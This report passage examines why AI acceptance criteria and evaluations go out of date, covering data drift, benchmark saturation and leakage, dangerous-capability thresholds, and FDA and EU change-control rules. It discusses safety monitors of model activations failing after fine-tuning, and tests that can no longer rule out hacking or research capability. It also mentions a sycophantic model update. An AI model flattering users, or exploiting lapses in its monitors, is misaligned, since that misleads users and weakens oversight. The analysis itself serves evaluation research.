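| Balanced random forest | 7.3% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Random forest | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% |

The models still removed between 40% and 78% of the false alarms, so factory staff who tracked only this reduction would have noticed little wrong.

The error rates jumped immediately and then showed no clear trend, which doesn't look like gradual ageing. The random split between training and test data is a likelier explanation. The data formed clusters that appeared only in certain periods, so most test boards probably closely resembled some of the training boards. The test measured how well the models handled more boards from the periods covered in training. Testing on the most recent part of the older half instead might have revealed the problem before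 "release". Some individual runs had also missed the targets on the original test, but the averages hid this.

This mistake is common. Pfab and Rothering compared four earlier studies of the same task and found that none had analysed how the data changed over time.

### Lending over nine years

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used a longer record of about 1.35 million consumer loans issued between 2007 and 2018, of which 20% ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued through 2009, then tested it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

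They measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. They also calculated how much each measure changed from one year to the next.

The study compared four policies for the lender: leaving the model unchanged, recalibrating it every year (adjusting its predicted probabilities to the previous year's defaults), retraining it every year on the previous three years of data, or acting only when the inputs had shifted enough. Under the last policy, the lender chose between recalibration and retraining based on the size of the shift and the model's recent performance.

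| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Average yearly movement | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly retraining gave the best predictions. Recalibration barely affected the AUC because it changes the predicted probabilities but hardly changes the order of the borrowers. It also made performance less steady than leaving the model alone, possibly because each year's adjustment partly fitted that year's noise. The difference in AUC between the retrained models and the unchanged model does not measure drift alone, since the retrained models may also have been trained on more loans.

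Rahman and Tabassum emphasise the fourth policy, which had the steadiest performance at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. That conclusion is much less certain because, with only nine years of data, the confidence intervals for yearly movement overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining). Rahman and Tabassum also derived the trigger thresholds from the same years on which they tested the policy, which a lender in 2010 could not have done.

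The costs are assumptions too. The study counts retraining as 5 and recalibration as 1, so the policy's one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, not 12. The total of 12 may include the model's initial training, which the study did not count for the policy of no updates. Steadiness is also a doubtful goal in itself, because a model that guessed at random every year would be steady.

### The Epic sepsis model

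Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

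The model performed badly at a new site from the start, so this case doesn't appear to be an example of drift, though people sometimes cite it as one. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the hospitalisations took place between December 2018 and October 2019, which left the model little time to decline after its release. Part of the gap also came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside evaluations of the same version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

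To see change over time, researchers have to follow the same hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily sepsis alerts nevertheless rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

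Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so the inputs had clearly changed. The extra alerts created a workload problem for the hospitals, but nobody measured accuracy, and some of the alerts may have been correct.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

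The differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the University of Michigan would have to respond to scores of 14 or more, but the threshold at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The evaluation also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a completed blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the 60% is not a share of everyone with sepsis.

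*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in the second version's performance over about five months at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and nearby. The researchers trained the model on visits from early 2023, ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, and calculated its performance each week. Staff never saw the scores, so the scores could not have changed their behaviour. Five months is short, but the training data were already more than nine months old when the study began.

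The definition of sepsis and patient urgency affected the AUC more than time did. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions the researchers used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it was 0.95 for emergency patients whom nurses rated less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care, among whom sepsis was far more common. The AUC does not in theory depend on the base rate, but when a hospital starts receiving sicker patients, sepsis becomes more common and patients also become harder to classify.

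### Rankings that held while predicted risks drifted

Several recent health studies found that a model kept ranking people well for years while its predicted risks became less accurate. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, researchers fixed a score in 2015 and applied it to every survey up to 2023. The AUC started at 0.859 and stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. But the number of adolescents who reported an attempt ranged from 83% to 102% of the number the score predicted.

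*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports on a model of severe tooth loss that was left unchanged after 2016. By 2024, its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the observed number of cases had fallen from 101% of the predicted number to 79%. A clinic that used the model to rank patients for appointments would hardly have noticed the change, but one that planned its budget from the predictions would have expected about 27% too many cases.

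*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* suggests a reason for this pattern. In a registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, the association with death changed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 risk factors, even after adjustment for the others. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk, because many of the changes partly cancelled out, but it predicted too many deaths overall in the final period. The study calls this level drift, which a simple adjustment of the baseline risk can correct. If the relative importance of the factors changes enough to spoil the ranking, developers must refit the model.

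*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and both accuracy and calibration declined in all three. A monitoring system triggered between two and six updates per model. The updates stabilised the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. The model for hospital readmission recovered on both measures.

An acceptance criterion based only on AUC would miss level drift. Developers who use a model's probabilities, for example to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, need to check calibration separately.

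### New versions of language models

A company that builds on someone else's language model may also face changes it did not choose. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*.

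Many people took the first result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the researchers had tested only primes, and argued that the model's habits had changed but not its ability. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so a test on composite numbers would have shown a huge improvement.

The objection is sound for a test made up entirely of primes, but it doesn't fully explain the scores of 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score 0% on primes alone and 50% on an even mix. The June score therefore looks like the result of giving the same answer every time on a mixed set, but doing so would not have produced the March score on that set. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to prompts that asked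 it to reason step by step.

These models are long out of date, and two versions three months apart are too little evidence to tell whether language models generally improve or decline. But the comparison shows that a named service can change a lot between versions. A change in a model's usual behavior can disrupt a customer as much as a loss of ability. If the railway's program searches each reply for the word "refund" and a new version of the model writes "reimbursement", passengers will go unpaid even though the model understands their requests.

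### Monitors, tools and memory

Updates can also disable the safeguards around a model. One safeguard is an activation monitor, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags content such as harmful requests or private data. Developers train the monitor on one version of the model and may keep using it after they update the model.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of monitor on two small open models after twelve kinds of update. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the monitors' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Monitors for private data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for monitors that predict whether the model will refuse.

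The 2,520 cases cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each repeated at six depths in the network and with five random seeds, so there are fewer independent trials than the total suggests. Results for much larger models could also differ. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of update is too large to dismiss.

The damage was usually reparable. A monitor retrained on the updated model recovered most of its performance, so the model still contained the information in a slightly different form. In a follow-up test, a second method realigned the model's internal activity without new labelled examples and repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

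Researchers have done less to measure how whole agents change as their memories, tools and tasks change. Mirto and colleagues argue that all these changes can cause agents to drift. In their review of 262 papers on validating agents, only 14 dealt mainly with whether results stay valid over time, while 105 dealt with behaviour. These counts describe what researchers study and don't measure how fast agents change.

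Memory could cause drift if, for example, a member of staff told the railway's assistant to make a one-off goodwill payment and the assistant saved a note that passengers on that route deserve goodwill payments. It would then treat later passengers differently from those in the release test, although the model and its instructions had not changed. A tester who starts every test with an empty memory would miss the problem.

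Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, make a broader argument that evidence about an AI system expires even if the system stays the same, because users and conditions change around it. They express confidence in a decision as a decaying curve, where t₀ is the date of the evidence and λ the speed of decay:

confidence(t) ≈ confidence(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

If λ were 0.1 per month, confidence would halve in about seven months. But Srivastava and Sah call the curve "illustrative rather than derived" and give no measured value of λ. Their suggestion that a stable classifier might need reassessment only after years, and an agent in a changing market after weeks, is a plausible guess. The measured cases fit a smooth curve badly: the inspection models failed on the first new slice, the sepsis alerts surged within weeks of a pandemic, and the suicide score's ranking barely changed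 in eight years. An organisation that reassessed every system on the same schedule would check some far too late and others more often than necessary.

### When the right answers come late or never

All the accuracy measurements above depend on eventually knowing the right answers, which often isn't possible after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, therefore propose that monitoring should estimate the risk that a system is breaking its requirements, and state the uncertainty, instead of reporting a single score. That uncertainty can be very large.

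Lenders must wait to learn whether borrowers default. A lender that counts defaults 12 months after each loan will not know the full result for loans issued in 2015 until the end of 2016. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that each year's results were complete when the lender chose its next update, so real updates would rest on older information and might work less well. Their data also covered only granted loans. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it cannot tell if its model has started rejecting the wrong people.

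The circuit-board model saves money by sending fewer boards to people, so the boards it passes would have no human verdicts to check it against. Pfab and Rothering mention inspecting a random sample of these boards. Suppose the cameras reject 10,000 boards a month, 100 of them truly defective, and the model passes about 6,600, including 7 defective ones, which is seven times the permitted number. If staff inspect a random 5% of the passed boards, about 330, they have a 70% chance of finding no defective boards (0.95^7). Checking the boards about which the model was least certain would probably find more, but would miss any defects that the model confidently passed.

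An AI system can influence the outcomes used to evaluate it. The standard definition in the sepsis evaluations counts a patient as infected only if staff order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert then counts as correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. A patient whose sepsis nobody notices or treats doesn't count as a missed case. In the evaluation of the second version at four health systems, the overall sepsis rate stayed close to its earlier level, which suggests that the alerts distorted the results little there. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rate may have been distorted in the same way.

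Without correct answers to compare against, a developer can still monitor the inputs and outputs for unusual changes. Such monitoring would have detected the surge in sepsis alerts within weeks, but would not have shown whether the extra alerts were right. It can also miss a serious fault. If the railway changes its compensation rules and nobody updates the assistant, the refunds will be wrong, but every chart will look normal because passengers will send and receive the same kinds of messages as before.

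## How acceptance criteria go out of date before release

The XM16E1, an early version of the M16 rifle that the US Army adopted in the 1960s, shows how an acceptance test can stop indicating readiness. The tests it had to pass did not require the ammunition that soldiers would later use. In 1964, according to Time magazine, the Army learned that DuPont could not mass-produce the original powder to the rifle's specifications. Another company went on to supply most of the ammunition, using a different powder. The new powder gave the bullet the required speed of 3,300 feet per second, but it also raised the rate of fire from about 850 to 1,000 shots a minute and left dirt behind, and the rifles tended to jam.

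The bullets were fast enough and the rifles passed their tests, but the criterion applied to a combination of rifle and ammunition that soldiers no longer used. A pass therefore showed little about how a rifle would work with the new ammunition. This could happen without anyone cheating or making a mistake in the testing.

AI developers change more parts of a system, and change them faster, than developers of conventional software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that frequent configuration changes, unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small input changes make it hard for testers to generalise from particular results. An acceptance criterion can lose its meaning before anyone outside the company has used the system, whereas drift affects a system already in use.

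### Saturation, leakage and lost relevance

A criterion that relies on a benchmark stops working when the benchmark becomes too easy. This happened to METR's time horizon measure, which estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time that skilled people take. METR reported a year later that most of the original tasks, from March 2025, took people eight hours or less. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

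In January 2026 METR introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new set also soon became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are so wide because, when a model completes most of the tasks, only a few long ones remain for locating its limit. If a developer had made "a time horizon below ten hours" a condition of release, the test could not have shown whether either model met it.

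Leakage makes a benchmark easier without anyone changing it. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it about a year and a half later, after finding that models could reproduce some of the original fixes. A company that had set a pass mark of 70% in 2024 would still have been using the same 500 problems, but a score of 70% had become weaker evidence of programming skill because a model could reach it partly from memory.

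The tasks in a test can also become less relevant to how people use the system. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly well defined, which suits short jobs. But people who work on something for months usually have to collaborate, and METR had no tasks in which a model exchanges several messages with a person. As companies give AI longer and messier work, success on isolated tasks becomes a less reliable sign that a model is ready for it.

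In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap grew between June and October. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from another index into time horizons and the companies' figures cover different work. But the conversion alone can't easily explain such a large gap, and a buyer who relied on the benchmark would probably expect too much.

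### Hazards nobody listed and uses nobody planned

Sometimes the test still works, but a new ability creates a danger the criteria don't cover. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners because of its hacking ability, although the safety policy it had adopted shortly before did not require the restriction. A release committee that checked only the listed thresholds could have approved the model for general use without breaking a rule.

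It is hard to keep acceptance criteria from going out of date by writing a longer list, because whoever writes it would have to predict a model's abilities and their consequences before the model exists. For example, the skills needed to fix a security flaw overlap with those needed to exploit it, so a developer who sets out to build a better coding model may also get a better hacking model.

A product's use can change during development too. In explaining the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Its safety evaluations suited a tool for information and writing, but did not show whether the model was a good confidant for someone in distress.

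The railway could make the same mistake with its assistant. Suppose managers decide halfway through development that the assistant should also tell passengers which stations have working lifts. It still refuses every refund on an invalid ticket and answers 94% of the old questions correctly, so it meets both criteria. But neither criterion tests its answers about lifts, and a wrong answer can leave a wheelchair user stranded on a platform.

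### What a year does to a criterion for software work

METR's figures make it possible to estimate how fast a criterion can age. Time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported. Over twelve months, that gives

growth = 2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

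If a company writes an acceptance criterion a year before release, the best models at release will have a time horizon about ten times as long as the best models had when the company wrote it.

Suppose the company is building a coding agent and wants to release it once customers can rely on it for their usual work. The best models have a horizon of five hours, and customers mostly give them jobs that would take a programmer a day. The company therefore requires the agent to complete at least 60% of a set of eight-hour tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, so a model with horizon h completes tasks of length t at roughly this rate:

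success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^0.86)

The exponent of 0.86 is an assumption for this example. It means the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. The table shows the results if models do not improve and if they improve at each of three rates.

| Progress over the year | Time horizon at release | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
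|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 40% | 14% |
| Doubling every 6.5 months | 18 hours | 67% | 33% |
| Growth to 27 hours | 27 hours | 74% | 42% |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 50 hours | 83% | 55% |

The agent meets the criterion in each of the last three rows. But customers will also have noticed that agents are improving, and by release they may be handing over a week's work at a time. The agent would then fail at 45% to 67% of its usual jobs, so it wouldn't be ready for customers even though it met the criterion.

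The second row uses the middle of METR's range for the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months. The third uses METR's estimates for actual models. The best public models went from about 5 hours in November 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, a little over fivefold. METR measured the later models on new and harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to treat the tenfold figure as a projection from a trend rather than a measured change between two models.

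#### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation assumes that the doubling time of 3.6 months is right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error, growth over a year would be between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A company can therefore be fairly confident that its criterion is going out of date quickly, but less confident about what models could do when it wrote the criterion.

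It also assumes that each doubling means about the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose at a nearly steady rate. The unevenness therefore matters less for a model going from 5 hours to 50, but METR has had few tasks long enough to check this.

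The trend may not apply to other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily use them for training. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. So the calculation does not imply that the railway's assistant will handle stranded passengers ten times better next year.

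A 50% success rate is low for important work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a time horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. No benchmark of that size and quality exists for week-long work, so a company that needs this reliability can't use the trend to infer how long a task AI can handle.

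Even people who know the data well have struggled to predict the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November estimate of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess. A company setting a criterion for next year should probably plan for several rates of progress.

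### When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability

Frontier developers also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as doing a researcher's job or helping someone build a biological weapon. They usually can't test such an ability directly, because that would take months or be dangerous, so they test the model on easier tasks that anyone with the ability could do. A model that fails those tasks almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too, because the real job is harder than the test.

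As models improve, they saturate the tests used to rule out a capability threshold, which leaves it unclear whether they have crossed it. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research, so the tests could no longer rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could become such a replacement within three months, even with improvements to the software around it.

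The staff had worked with the model, so they knew things that no benchmark measures, such as whether it noticed its own mistakes. But there were only 16 of them. If they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with as many as 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and "entry-level researcher" is a vague term. Their judgement was reasonable evidence, but outsiders can't repeat it as they could a benchmark.

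OpenAI responded differently to the same difficulty when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that month. It had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish, but could not rule out that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards. This makes sense when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. But if developers can't rule out the threshold for any new model, every model gets the same treatment and the threshold no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A developer then needs a higher threshold and new tests for it.

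Anthropic was even less confident about Mythos Preview, and by the autumn it had let outsiders examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based largely on internal evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

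METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. An independent opinion is better than the developer's alone, but a reader who disagrees with METR can't point to a flawed piece of evidence, as engineers could with the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR reduced this problem somewhat by listing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

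### Gains after the test

A test measures a model together with the instructions, tools and time evaluators give it. People may later find a better combination, and the model will then do things it could not do in the test, even though nobody has retrained it. A clearer prompt can get it to check its work. A search tool can supply facts it lacks, and a better harness can break a long job into steps and save the results of each.

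The gain from repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks in one attempt, and the developer's threshold is 50%. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked may try three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. But attempts are often far from independent, as in Zhou and colleagues' repeated runs, and repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. The gain is between zero and 36 percentage points, so the developer would have to measure it.

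Opus 4.6 shows how much the setup can matter. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and the company had chosen a 300-fold speed-up to represent about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new harness but less than half that with the standard one, which put it below the 300-fold threshold. If Anthropic had tried only the standard harness, a customer could have been the first to discover that the model could pass the threshold.

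Developers can reduce this risk by testing with the best tools they have and leaving a margin below the threshold. The staff survey for Opus 4.6 included such a margin, since staff answered about three months of further improvements. But evaluators can't try every tool that someone may build later, and a three-month margin gives little assurance about a model that people will use for two years. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can keep improving the tools around it for as long as copies exist.

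### The lag in formal standards

Companies can revise their own criteria in a few weeks, but standards bodies take years to produce documents because they need agreement from many parties. In February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the Defense Department's guidebook still left some of the problems of testing generative AI to future editions, even though it is only guidance.

The European Union's AI Act depends heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the EU then publishes in its Official Journal. A high-risk AI system, such as certain hiring software, that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without such a standard, a developer has to work out for itself what a general legal requirement means in practice and how to prove that its system complies.

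The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared, and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management at AI providers, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the same presumption of compliance.

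The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only bought itself time. The criticism is fair with regard to the standards, because a later deadline doesn't make them easier to write. But enforcing the rules on schedule would have left companies without the standards that were supposed to explain how to comply.

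In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for setting a European standard, in any field, from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Speed can conflict with openness, because outsiders need time to read drafts and object to them. The next month Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

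Even four years is much longer than the benchmarks described above stayed in use. METR replaced its first set of tasks after ten months, and SWE-bench Verified lasted about eighteen. A standard that named a particular benchmark and pass mark would probably be out of date by the time it was published. A quality management standard avoids this by describing how an organisation should set and check its own criteria. It will still apply when the models have changed, but it doesn't provide a test of whether a particular system is ready.

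### Whether outcome criteria last longer

If the Army had required its rifles to jam no more than once in 1,000 shots with whatever ammunition soldiers were using, the rifles would have failed the test after the change of powder, as they should have. Criteria that state the desired outcome may generally last longer than proxies, which measure something easier that usually goes along with it. Unlike a score on a driving simulator, the criterion "fewer injuries per mile than human drivers" can't leak into training data and won't become irrelevant as long as people care about injuries.

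Outcome criteria still need a fair comparison. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock used a national figure for American drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. Waymo compares its own 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 3.77, nearly five times the older figure. The two human rates measure different things, because Waymo's covers city streets and includes crashes that nobody reported to the police. But a regulator who had set a limit of 0.77 in 2016 would now see Waymo as barely better than human drivers instead of 82% better. A rule requiring fewer injuries than human drivers have on the same roads, counted in the same way, would have stayed useful for longer than a fixed number.

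An outcome measure can also miss problems. Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones without hurting anyone, so a criterion based on injuries would not have stopped them. Some apparent outcomes are only proxies, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, which came from real users but did not measure whether the model was good for them.

The biggest drawback of criteria based on real-world outcomes is that the results come too late. Waymo could measure its injury rate only after release. Anthropic's threshold of fitting two years of AI progress into one has the same problem. Models can't saturate it as they saturated the research tasks, but if the company waited for the outcome, it would learn that a model had crossed the threshold only after research had sped up. Before release, developers still have to predict the outcome from tests and staff judgement, and replace those tests as models saturate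 them.

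## Approval rules that allow for change

The maker of software that reads chest scans may want to retrain it every few months. Requiring full approval for each version would delay improvements for patients, but approving only the first would leave later versions unchecked by anyone outside the company. The United States and the European Union have both adopted a compromise in which the developer describes future changes during the product's first assessment.

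### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. It published the current recommendations for AI devices in August 2025, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). They are not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a federal statute gives the agency the power to approve the plans. Staff explained the three parts of a plan in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version:

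- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

For example, the maker of the scan software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 92% and a specificity of at least 88% on 1,000 new scans from five hospitals. If the company follows the protocol and the retrained version meets both criteria, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. It only has to document the change and its analysis.

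If the specificity turns out to be 87%, the plan doesn't cover the change, and the company will usually need a new approval. Altering the plan usually requires a new approval too, so the company can't simply lower the criterion to 87%. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers, stress that the company must make each change exactly as the FDA authorised it.

Researchers found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of the 43 plans, 83% reported a protocol and 74% explained how users would learn about changes. The researchers could not tell why so few companies had a plan. Some may not intend to make large changes, and others may find it hard to specify a test for a version they have not built.

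The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The provider, usually the system's developer, must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it at the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider fixed at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

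| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk AI systems |
| Changes that need no new assessment | Those in an authorised plan, if they meet its criteria | Those the provider planned at the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose |
| Who checks the planned changes | The FDA | For most hiring, credit and similar systems, the provider itself; for some other systems, an outside body |
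| Status in December 2026 | In use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The third row matters most. An American manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that its criteria are strict enough, while the provider of a hiring system in the EU can write and assess its own list of planned changes. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but by then employers may have used several new versions. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, but only until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers a reason not to improve them.

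### How ten approvals can lose ten points

An approval rule for updates has to allow for noise in the scores, and for updates whose main benefit is something other than a higher score, such as lower cost. The railway might therefore accept a new version of its assistant if it scores no more than one point below the current one. If the assistant starts at 94% and each update lowers its score by one point, it will score 84% after ten updates, even though every approval followed the rule.

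Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose the railway compares two versions on 2,000 questions, and on 4% of them one version is right and the other is wrong. An update that is really half a point worse will pass about 87% of the time.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug research, where a company may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, which may have been approved the same way. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, simulated long series of updates under several approval policies. Bio-creep happened regularly under simple policies that did not control how often they approved bad updates. Policies that controlled this error limited the decline and still approved most useful updates. The guarantee of error control relied on the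 assumption that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same.

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original version. If the railway allows a loss of one point from the original 94%, the true accuracy should stay near 93% or above, however many updates it makes. But an unacceptable update can still pass by luck. If each one has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

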